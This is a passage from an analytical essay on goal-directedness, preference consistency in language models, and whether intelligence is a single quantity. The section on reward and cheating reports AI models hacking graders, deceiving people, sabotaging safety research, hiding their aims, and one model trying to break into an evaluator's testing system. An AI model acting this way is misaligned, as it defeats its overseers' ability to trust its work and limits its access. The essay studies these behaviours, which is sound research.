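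This method has the same weakness as the Legg-Hutter measure, since the length of a description depends on the reference machine. A difficulty specific to this method is that a planner that pursues a goal is itself a program, so it can appear among the device descriptions. The shortest device description therefore never exceeds the shortest agent description by more than the length of that planner, however complicated the behaviour is. Orseau and colleagues can weaken this effect by also penalising devices for computing time, but they then have to penalise the agent descriptions as well, because the time agents spend planning is not counted.

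### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score for how much better someone can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain objective than by guessing at random. The system need not pursue the objective well. For each level of success, the method finds the most random policy that achieves it, then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actions.

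Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally often on the left and the right. The mouse can smell which end the cheese is at, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes an interest in cheese gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards it. Using natural logarithms, the average log-probability of the mouse's actual moves is

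0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The same calculation for other mice, and for a different supposed goal, gives:

| The mouse's behaviour | Score for "getting cheese" | Score for "going left" |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
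| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

The mouse that avoids cheese gets a high score because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it, though giving the score a minus sign would correct this. The mouse that always goes left is like the twitching robot. It gets the highest possible score if its goal is taken to be its own action, but zero if the goal is cheese. MacDermott and colleagues can therefore avoid the triviality objection by measuring goals that refer only to the results of actions.

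They also tested optimal policies on a small grid with a cliff, and found that the score for reaching the goal fell as they made the goal area larger. This is desirable because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is trying to succeed. But the score can be misleadingly low if researchers don't think of the right goal, and they may be unable to calculate it for large systems. The score also covers only the situations the system normally encounters, where a habit can look like a goal.

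Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) address this last problem in *Discovering Agents* by asking whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. In their example, a mouse on ice reaches the side it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If the experimenters reverse the odds and give the mouse time to learn this, going right gets the cheese only 30% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese will then switch to the left, while one that goes right out of habit won't.

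A thermostat fails this test because it would keep turning on the heater even if the heater cooled the room. The thermostat and its designers pass when treated as one system, since the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy doesn't. Some recent models do adapt after training, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

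Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such measure can be objective. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. With two mice, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff, and modelling what each believes about the other soon becomes too complex to calculate. Looking inside the system may not help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second program could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. They conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

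They are right that someone has to choose the candidate goals, but the results aren't arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the candidates and the surroundings will calculate the same score. The observers can also distinguish between many candidates by experiment, for instance by offering the mouse a choice between cheese and grain. The result with the networks applies only to one way of reading raw weights, and the studies of Leela's network described earlier did find signs of looking ahead in its internal activity.

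### When the explanation claim is testable

The explanation claim says something that could be false if its supporters do the following:

1. State the objective before they see the behaviour they want to explain, and in terms of something other than the system's own actions.
2. Compare its predictions with those of a description that mentions no goal, such as a habit or a mechanism, and take into account how complicated each description is.
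3. Change the surroundings so that the two descriptions predict different actions.

Several rivals of the optimisation view become more precise when stated this way. Brooks's robot Herbert reached out whenever its wheels stopped. If someone jammed its wheels in an empty corridor, the mechanism would predict a reach, while the goal of collecting cans would predict none. The mutant bacteria that swim towards a sugar they can't digest are a real example of such a mismatch between mechanism and goal. Gigerenzer's "take the best" rule also counts as a rival, because it predicts that people will ignore further cues even when those cues would change the answer. Goals may still explain behaviour, but how well they do so has to be tested one system at a time.

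The architecture view complements the explanation claim more than it competes with it, because Soar and ACT-R add predictions about delays and mistakes to those derived from a goal. Curiosity and novelty search support a version of that claim in which the objectives are unusual but still lead to predictions that could fail. Specific active-inference models are testable in the same way, though the free-energy principle behind them isn't.

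This doesn't affect the enactive claim that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own, because that claim isn't about behaviour. An enactive theorist could accept that a robot's high score measures how useful it is to assume the robot has a goal, and still hold that it has no goals of its own.

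## Whether more capable AI systems behave more like optimisers

The forecast that AI systems will behave more like optimisers of a single consistent objective as they grow more capable is about behaviour, so experiments can count for or against it. Some researchers have tested whether larger language models have more consistent preferences, and whether their mistakes all go in the same direction. Others have looked for search inside trained networks, or observed what models do when cheating would earn a better score.

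### Choices between pairs of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and let it answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

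They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², instead of a single number. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

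Suppose outcomes A, B and C have mean utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose B over A 84% of the time, C over B 84% of the time, and C over A 98% of the time. If a model's preferences don't fit a common scale, predictions like the last one will fail. The researchers could therefore test each utility function on choices they hadn't used to calculate it.

Across 23 models, these predictions became more accurate as the models grew. The largest models had circular preferences, like Ann's for fruit, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the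 highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

This is the best evidence for the forecast claim, but two other results from the same study fit it less well. The first is that larger models' choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later more closely followed a *hyperbolic* rule, in which the value of a sum falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. Suppose the rule divides a sum by one plus the delay in years. Then $1,000 now beats $1,500 in a year, which is worth only $750, but $1,500 in six years beats $1,000 in five. Someone who follows this rule will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind when the smaller one becomes available. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test for such reversals, but it is odd to treat a better fit to a rule that produces them as a sign of growing consistency.

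In the other result, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Yet it may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. A single utility function should account for both the choices and the denial.

A consistent ranking also doesn't show that a model acts on it. A model trained on a lot of text about what people value could rank 500 outcomes sensibly and do nothing to bring any of them about.

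### Preferences on a ladder

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should also extend to new cases. For example, someone who prefers A to B should normally still prefer A if A had more of what makes it desirable.

To test this, the researchers took statements from the earlier study and turned each into a ladder of seven, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above. A ladder about a river might run from a river where nothing can live to one that has fully recovered. Another AI model checked the order, and 100 ladders passed. The researchers then compared every statement on a ladder with each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair.

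Each ladder and comparison statement give a curve of seven win rates, and the curve counts as consistent if it never falls. For example, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 passes. If the fifth number were 0.48 the curve would fail, because the model would be choosing a better statement slightly less often than a worse one. The share of consistent curves for six models was:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
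|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, while size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 60.0% without reasoning. When a model compared two statements from the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding the ladders.

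The test is very strict about small dips, though. On average, a curve that never falls could account for about 93% of the variation in a model's win rates, so most of the failures were minor. Flat curves also pass, including that of a model that rejects all seven river statements in favour of the comparison and so has a win rate of zero throughout. This probably helped Opus 4.6, whose average curve was notably flat. Only 58.0% of its curves with reasoning had a statistically clear upward trend, the lowest share of any model. An early version of GLM-4.5, trained only to predict text, had such a trend in 87.4% of its curves but passed the strict test in 10.1%.

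The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Large models rank outcomes in a broadly consistent way, though smaller inconsistencies remain. The findings of Ajayi and colleagues weaken the idea that size alone removes these inconsistencies. How a developer trains a model, and whether it reasons before answering, seem to matter at least as much as size.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

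Another way to test the forecast claim is to look at how models fail. A capable system with the wrong objective should keep making the same kind of mistake, whereas a system with no stable objective should make different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

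*Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* measures how much its answers differ from that average. They define *error-incoherence* as variance's share of the total error.

Take a question with four possible answers, of which A is correct. Write each response as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the others, and measure error by squared distance. A model that always answers B has an error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2, all of it bias. Four possible models compare as follows:

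| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each answer equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The researchers mainly used a version based on logarithms, but found similar patterns with this one. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would resist being changed.

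On all of these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were less consistent in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

This result is compatible with the finding that reasoning makes preferences more consistent. The ladder study compared models with reasoning switched on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts with the same settings. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, most became slightly more consistent. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is struggling.

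Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were equally inconsistent or more so, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

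### Whether inconsistent errors rule out consistent goals

RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that variance's share of the error is weak evidence of whether a model has goals. A model scores as highly incoherent if its errors are random, even if they are tiny. The last row of the table has the same problem. When a model gives only two answers to a question, variance's share equals the model's chance of being right, so a model that is right 99% of the time scores 99%.

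Varied behaviour can also serve a constant goal. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to pick each move a third of the time, and a commenter on RobertM's essay points out that the measure would treat this play as incoherent however good it was. So it matters whether researchers measure a system's moves or its results.

The study's defenders reasonably argue that it bears on a common theory of AI risk, in which training produces a powerful general ability to achieve things before it produces the right goals. A system like that should fail competently and in the same direction each time, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against the theory. One commenter who makes this argument still calls the evidence extremely weak. In a later copy of the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers adds that a deceptive model would consistently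 produce an outcome people didn't want, which the method would record as bias. RobertM answers that such a model would behave well while anyone was measuring it, so its real goal wouldn't affect the results.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the link with reasoning length. A short argument may support only one or two answers to a question, while a long argument could make several look plausible. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and would appear whoever answered them.

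After these criticisms, Hägele and colleagues rewrote their summary. They now describe the relationship between intelligence and inconsistent errors as inconsistent, and limit the claim to errors on tasks with a known correct result. They still argue that making a system act as an optimiser takes considerable effort, because almost none of the possible systems of this kind do. They are right that such systems are rare, but systems that produce grammatical English are also rare, and training produces those.

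Companies are trying to build AI agents that can finish long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To do equally well on 1,000 steps, it must get 99.9% of them right or learn to notice and correct its mistakes. Agents that keep steering towards the same result therefore have a greater advantage on longer tasks.

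This argument supports only one part of the forecast claim, that more capable agents are more consistent within each task. The other part is that a single objective comes to govern all their tasks, and nothing about long tasks requires that. An agent can persistently pursue one result when it repairs a program and a different one when it plans someone's holiday. Similarly, people who get better at each of their projects don't usually find that all the projects serve one purpose.

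### Search inside trained networks

Behaviour alone may not show whether a system is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' narrower sense, which requires an internal search. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that plays strong chess without a programmed search, but the studies of Leela's network suggest that training alone can give a network some look-ahead.

Clearer evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner can get stuck and make the puzzle impossible. Success therefore depends on thinking ahead. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a network on these puzzles, without a search procedure or a separate model of the game. The network became very good at them, and solved more when it had extra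 time to compute before moving.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues trained simple detectors to read the internal activity of a network of this type and predict, for each square, which way the network would later move or push a box. The predicted routes formed and improved over successive steps of computation, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, the network often followed that route instead. So the network used the information it contained about its future moves to choose them.

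Mazeika and colleagues have weaker evidence of the same kind for language models. Their detectors predicted an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity, and were more accurate in larger models. But this shows only that the activity contains information about the utility. A detector might also be able to predict the length of a sentence from a model's activity, and that wouldn't show that the model was trying to write long sentences.

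Training can therefore produce an optimiser even in the narrow sense. This removes one objection to the forecast claim, which is that ordinary neural networks can't search or plan. But the Sokoban network plans only for the boxes in its current puzzle and has no aims outside it, so a system can search very well and still have no lasting objective.

### Reward and what a system learns to pursue

If training does produce a lasting objective, the obvious candidate is reward, since training increases it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejected this inference in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training program changes the network's weights θ after each action by

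Δθ = α · R · ∇ log Pr(a|s),

where Pr(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in situation s, ∇ log Pr(a|s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small number that keeps the changes gradual. A high reward strengthens whatever calculations led to the action. The reward itself is only a multiplier in the training program. The network usually doesn't observe it, and needn't represent it.

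Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the calculations that led to success, which were about rubbish and bins. Suppose the robot later learns about the button and considers pressing it. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but a robot that cares about rubbish has no reason to want that. The robot has also never earned a reward for thinking about the button.

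An agent can learn a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and the agent had learned to go right.

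Turner's argument is compatible with "Reward is enough", because reward could produce every ability an agent has without becoming its goal. His argument also leaves open the possibility that some systems will pursue reward. A language model may know enough about how developers train models to work out what the grader checks. Satisfying the grader is rewarded in many different tasks, so training could strengthen this habit more than any habit that suits only one task. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how they are being evaluated and deliberately break the rules to get a high reward. Earlier systems mostly found such tricks by accident.

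An experiment at Anthropic suggests that what a model learns depends on more than the reward. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and rewarded it when the cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. It did far less of this deception and sabotage when the training instructions allowed cheating, and more when they strictly forbade it. Rewarding the same kind of cheating therefore led to quite different dispositions, as one would expect from Turner's argument.

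After further training to correct it, the first model behaved well in conversation but still behaved badly when programming. This difference is hard to explain with a single objective, unless the model was hiding its aims in conversation, as its written reasoning sometimes suggested.

### Cheating on tests

AI models cheat often enough for researchers to compare their rates. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security startup Gray Swan gives 20 models ordinary tasks that they could pretend to complete by cheating, and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Thaman's earlier *Reward Hacking Benchmark*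 (2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models.

Cheating doesn't appear to rise steadily with capability in these figures, since some of the strongest models cheat least. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend either. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to cheat at finding a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer network. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them. Gray Swan agrees that cheating is often a habit learned in training, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A model that earns rewards for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the task.

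Some cheating looks like the pursuit of a goal. When a setup mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible, the model kept looking for a way round it, and eventually wrote and ran a program on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system. MIRI, which has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that some described what they had done as permitted.

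We can't infer a model's goal from its persistence within one task. Its goal may have been to get a high score, or to give the user the string by any available means, or it may just have learned to try every other method when the first one fails. We can't distinguish these possibilities using Gray Swan's averages. A model with a rate of 62.8% could be cheating every time in about 16 of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, which would suggest a stable rule for when to cheat. It could also be cheating in roughly five runs out of eight in each scenario, which would suggest something more like chance.

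A low rate of cheating is just as ambiguous. The model may consistently try to do what the user meant, which would be a coherent objective and a good one. But training may instead have removed particular tricks, or the model may behave well when a task looks like a test. So a fall in cheating as models improve wouldn't count against the forecast claim, nor would a rise confirm it.

Researchers could learn more by varying the incentive to cheat. They might give a model the same programming task in three forms: one with a grader it can fool, one with no grader, and one in which honest work is quicker than cheating. A model that optimises for a high score should cheat only in the first, whereas a model with a habit of tampering with tests should sometimes do so in all three, even when it gains nothing. If the forecast claim is right, the more capable the model, the more fully a single objective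 will explain these results, and the same objective will predict what the model does in conversation, in research and in managing someone's money.

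## Whether intelligence is one thing, and what standards a theory of it must meet

The forecast that AI systems become more consistent as they grow more capable assumes that we can rank them by capability. Two versions of one model are easy to rank, but a language model and a robot, or a person and an ant, are harder to compare. A theory could explain what intelligence is and how to measure it if intelligence is a single quantity, but there may be nothing for a single theory to explain if the word covers many unrelated abilities.

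### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, whether the object is a planet or a billiard ball. Fitness, roughly an organism's expected number of offspring, is just as important in biology, but biologists have no general formula for calculating it from an organism's traits. White fur hides a hare in snow but exposes it in a forest, so a full account of the hare's fitness would have to describe the whole animal and its surroundings.

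Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness, because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. He later added that a useful concept may make no sense when taken to its limit. One hare can be fitter than another, but nobody can describe a perfectly fit organism. If intelligence is similar, an ideal agent such as AIXI is the wrong starting point for a theory of it.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, replied that a fairly simple theory of intelligence should exist even though particular minds are complicated. Similarly, we expect a fairly simple theory of which continents a planet can have, even though we don't expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. A theory of intelligence would likewise cover the range of possible minds rather than one brain. Kosoy also argued that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because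 it consists of the rules we use to find physical theories. The second argument gives more reason to expect a simple theory of ideal reasoning than of reasoning with little time and memory.

Another participant objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one about n^2.4. The best minds might similarly be the hardest to describe. Kosoy answered that mathematicians could still work out how much faster an algorithm can get with each increase in complexity, and that a theory of intelligence could do the same for minds.

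Biology suggests a compromise. Biologists have no general formula for what makes an organism fit, but they have exact laws for the effects of differences in fitness. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish carry a certain gene, and carriers leave 10% more descendants than the others. After one generation the carriers' share is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.5), or 52.4%. The calculation is the same for any gene with this effect, but finding out why a gene helps takes separate research. A theory of intelligence could similarly have general laws about performance, experience and computation, and leave the workings of each mind to separate study. Abram Demski defended the search for a theory along these lines, arguing that even if intelligence resembles fitness, biologists were right to want a theory of evolution.

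### One capacity or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions that researchers often hold without stating them. *Realists* believe that all intelligent systems approximate one universal process, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how close they come to it. *Pluralists* believe that there are many kinds of intelligence, that each makes sense only in its own surroundings, and that ranking them is impossible or meaningless.

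Their example is the desert ant, which searches for food on ground with few landmarks. The ant keeps track of how far it has gone in each direction and combines the results, a method called *path integration*. An ant that has walked 40 metres east and then 30 metres north is 50 metres from its nest, and can run straight back along a line it has never travelled. In a forest, where obstacles and landmarks are common, navigating by landmarks works much better.

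A realist holds that the ant and the forest animal solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist answers that human observers impose the category "path planning", and that an ant in a desert and a person in a forest have different problems because they have different bodies and surroundings. Oldenburg and colleagues, making the pluralist case, describe the ants as following chemical gradients. This conflicts with their own account of path integration, but the pluralist argument doesn't depend on this detail.

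Experiments on ants support the realist on one point. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf attached stilts to the legs of ants that had just walked to a feeder. On the way home the ants overshot their nest, as they would if they measured distance by their steps. Tobias Merkle, Markus Knaden and Wehner found in the same year that ants returning from a more distant feeder searched a wider area for the nest. Errors build up over a longer journey, so a wider search is sensible, and a ship's navigator without landmarks should do the same. The abstract problem is therefore more than a label, because it helps to predict what very different navigators will do.

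However, two systems can share a problem without belonging on a single scale of intelligence. An ant finds its way across a bare desert better than a person without instruments, and the person is better at most other things. If we call one system more intelligent than another only when it does at least as well at every task and better at some, most pairs will be unranked. A complete ranking requires weights for different tasks, and the Legg-Hutter measure gets its weights from the choice of reference machine. So it is reasonable to be a realist about shared problems and a pluralist about rankings. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for such mixed positions.

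*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that even human intelligence is not general. Its example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess only by human standards, since chess programs easily beat him. But people can also learn medicine, plumbing and advanced mathematics, none of which existed when human brains evolved, and a theory of intelligence should explain that breadth even if it has limits.

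Pluralism has a more serious difficulty. If we may judge a strategy only in its own surroundings, every species that survives is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one surviving species from another. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence, and suggest that other properties would serve pluralists better, such as how efficient, innovative or dangerous to others a system is. But these properties also involve comparing systems. A pluralist who uses them admits that some comparisons between very different systems make sense, and must explain why comparisons of intelligence don't.

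The pluralist's best reply is to compare systems on specific tasks and not combine the results into an overall score. We can rank sprinters by their times and weightlifters by their lifts without ranking all athletes. This keeps the word "intelligence" useful, but the pluralist must still explain why people who are good at one mental task are usually good at others.

### No free lunch

Pluralists can also appeal to the *no-free-lunch theorems*. In one version, which Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) discuss in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learning method gets an average of 50% of unseen cases right across all possible problems of sorting things into two classes, with each problem weighted equally.

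Suppose a learner has tasted three of five berries and found them all sweet. The other two could both be sweet, both be sour, or be one of each in either order. A learner who guesses that both are sweet gets 2, 0, 1 and 1 right in these four cases, an average of one out of two. A learner who guesses that both are sour gets the same average. If all four cases are equally likely, tasting three berries provides no information about the others.

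The theorem is correct, but it assumes a world without patterns, because a dataset chosen at random from all possible datasets is almost certainly incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and most of these sets of labels could be compressed far more than would be likely by chance. They also converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and used them to train networks designed for images. The networks learned patterns that held for new cases even though the tables had no spatial structure, so very different real problems evidently have some structure in common.

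Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states that all search methods do equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set contains every rearrangement of each problem's values. If the set included a map of hills, for example, it would also have to include every map made by shuffling the heights of the points. Nearly all of these maps are jagged noise, on which "keep going uphill" is useless, though the rule often works on real hills.

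The theorems rule out a method that is best in every conceivable world, but realists don't need one. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, ignoring the world's structure would make general intelligence futile, which contradicts experience. The theorems show that any theory of intelligence must state its assumptions about the world, but not how much structure different problems share, so they can't settle whether one method could be good at nearly all the problems that arise.

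### Evidence for a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a general ability, *g*, to explain this. One way to estimate the strength of such a factor is to find the weighted total of the test scores that captures the largest share of the differences between people. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, this share is

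(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Five unrelated tests would therefore give 20%, and five tests with pairwise correlations of 0.4 would give 52%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual figure for people at 40% to 60%.

Some animals have a similar factor. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* cites experiments in which one factor accounted for 38% to 43% of the differences between mice on five learning tasks. By the formula above, this implies fairly weak correlations between tasks, of 0.2 to 0.3. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes that such tasks may all depend on one mechanism, such as learning by association, which would produce a common factor without any general intelligence. The results vary between species. Song sparrows had two factors, and *A Modular Mind?* describes a study in which one factor was not enough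 to explain the differences between chimpanzees.

A single common factor explains more of the variation in test scores among language models than among people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70%, but also finds signs of two smaller factors. Krakauer obtained 90% for 19 models on five tests. This is partly because newer models are better at everything, and the figure fell to 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time.

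Krakauer argues that the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from late 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. Strong models also get similar scores on easy tests, which leaves fewer real differences to correlate.

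Krakauer also finds that, once the common factor is removed from the five tests, the remaining correlations are mostly negative and average −0.24. This average is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems, because subtracting a total to which five tests contribute about equally leaves correlations that average about −0.25 whatever the tests measure. The pattern of correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science questions still went together, as did school arithmetic and programming.

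A common factor doesn't prove a common ability. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed that the factor could arise from many small abilities. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent abilities and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 of the 500 abilities each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no ability is general. Abilities that help one another develop would also produce correlations.

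*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the factor is also a feature of a group, not of any one member. Pocket calculators that differed only in speed would have a perfect common factor on timed arithmetic tests, but none of them would be generally intelligent. The factor in language models may likewise come from what they share, such as similar designs and overlapping training text.

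The factor in models may also differ from the one in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor across 156 models, then compared ten models with 11 people on a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes. People scored 0.878 out of 1 on a hard version with pictures, and nearly perfectly when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. Several models scored near zero on the same version even with the full record. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information about the game. These models have since been superseded, but the result shows that a single score can hide opposite weaknesses.

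The evidence supports using a general score to compare similar systems, such as language models of the same period. It doesn't show that a single mechanism produces the score, or that people, ants and language models belong on the same scale.

### Criteria for a definition

If no experiment can show which definition of intelligence is true, we need another way to choose one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, as Wang did before him:

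- *Similarity.* The new definition should fit most of the cases in which people already use the word. It may depart from ordinary usage for a good reason, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish.
- *Exactness.* It should mean the same thing to everyone who applies it.
- *Fruitfulness.* It should help scientists to state laws and make predictions.
- *Simplicity.* It should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

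These criteria can conflict. "The speed at which someone solves 1,000 equations" is exact and simple, but it isn't what people mean by intelligence. Chen finds a different weakness in each of several established definitions:

| Intelligence as | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Fruitful in research on people | May not reflect an AI system's abilities outside the test |
| Solving complex problems | Simple and familiar | "Complex" is vague |
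| Maximising reward | Simple | Conflicts with ordinary usage |
| Adapting to an environment | Widely accepted by experts | Could include bacteria |

Chen's case against the reward definition is uneven. Chen objects that it favours agents that grab whatever they can get now, but this doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's version, which counts an agent's total reward. Chen also imagines a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes to earn more reward by washing them. Many people would hesitate to call this robot intelligent, but a defender can answer that it is cleverly pursuing a badly chosen reward.

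Chen proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions. This covers planning and learning, but "benefit" requires some standard of what is good for the system, which brings an objective back into the definition.

Carnap also divided concepts into those that sort things, such as "warm", those that compare them, such as "warmer", and those that measure them, such as temperature. The last kind is usually the most fruitful. At present "more intelligent" works as a comparison in many cases, but no measure of intelligence is as well established as temperature.

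### Levels of explanation and kinds of rigour

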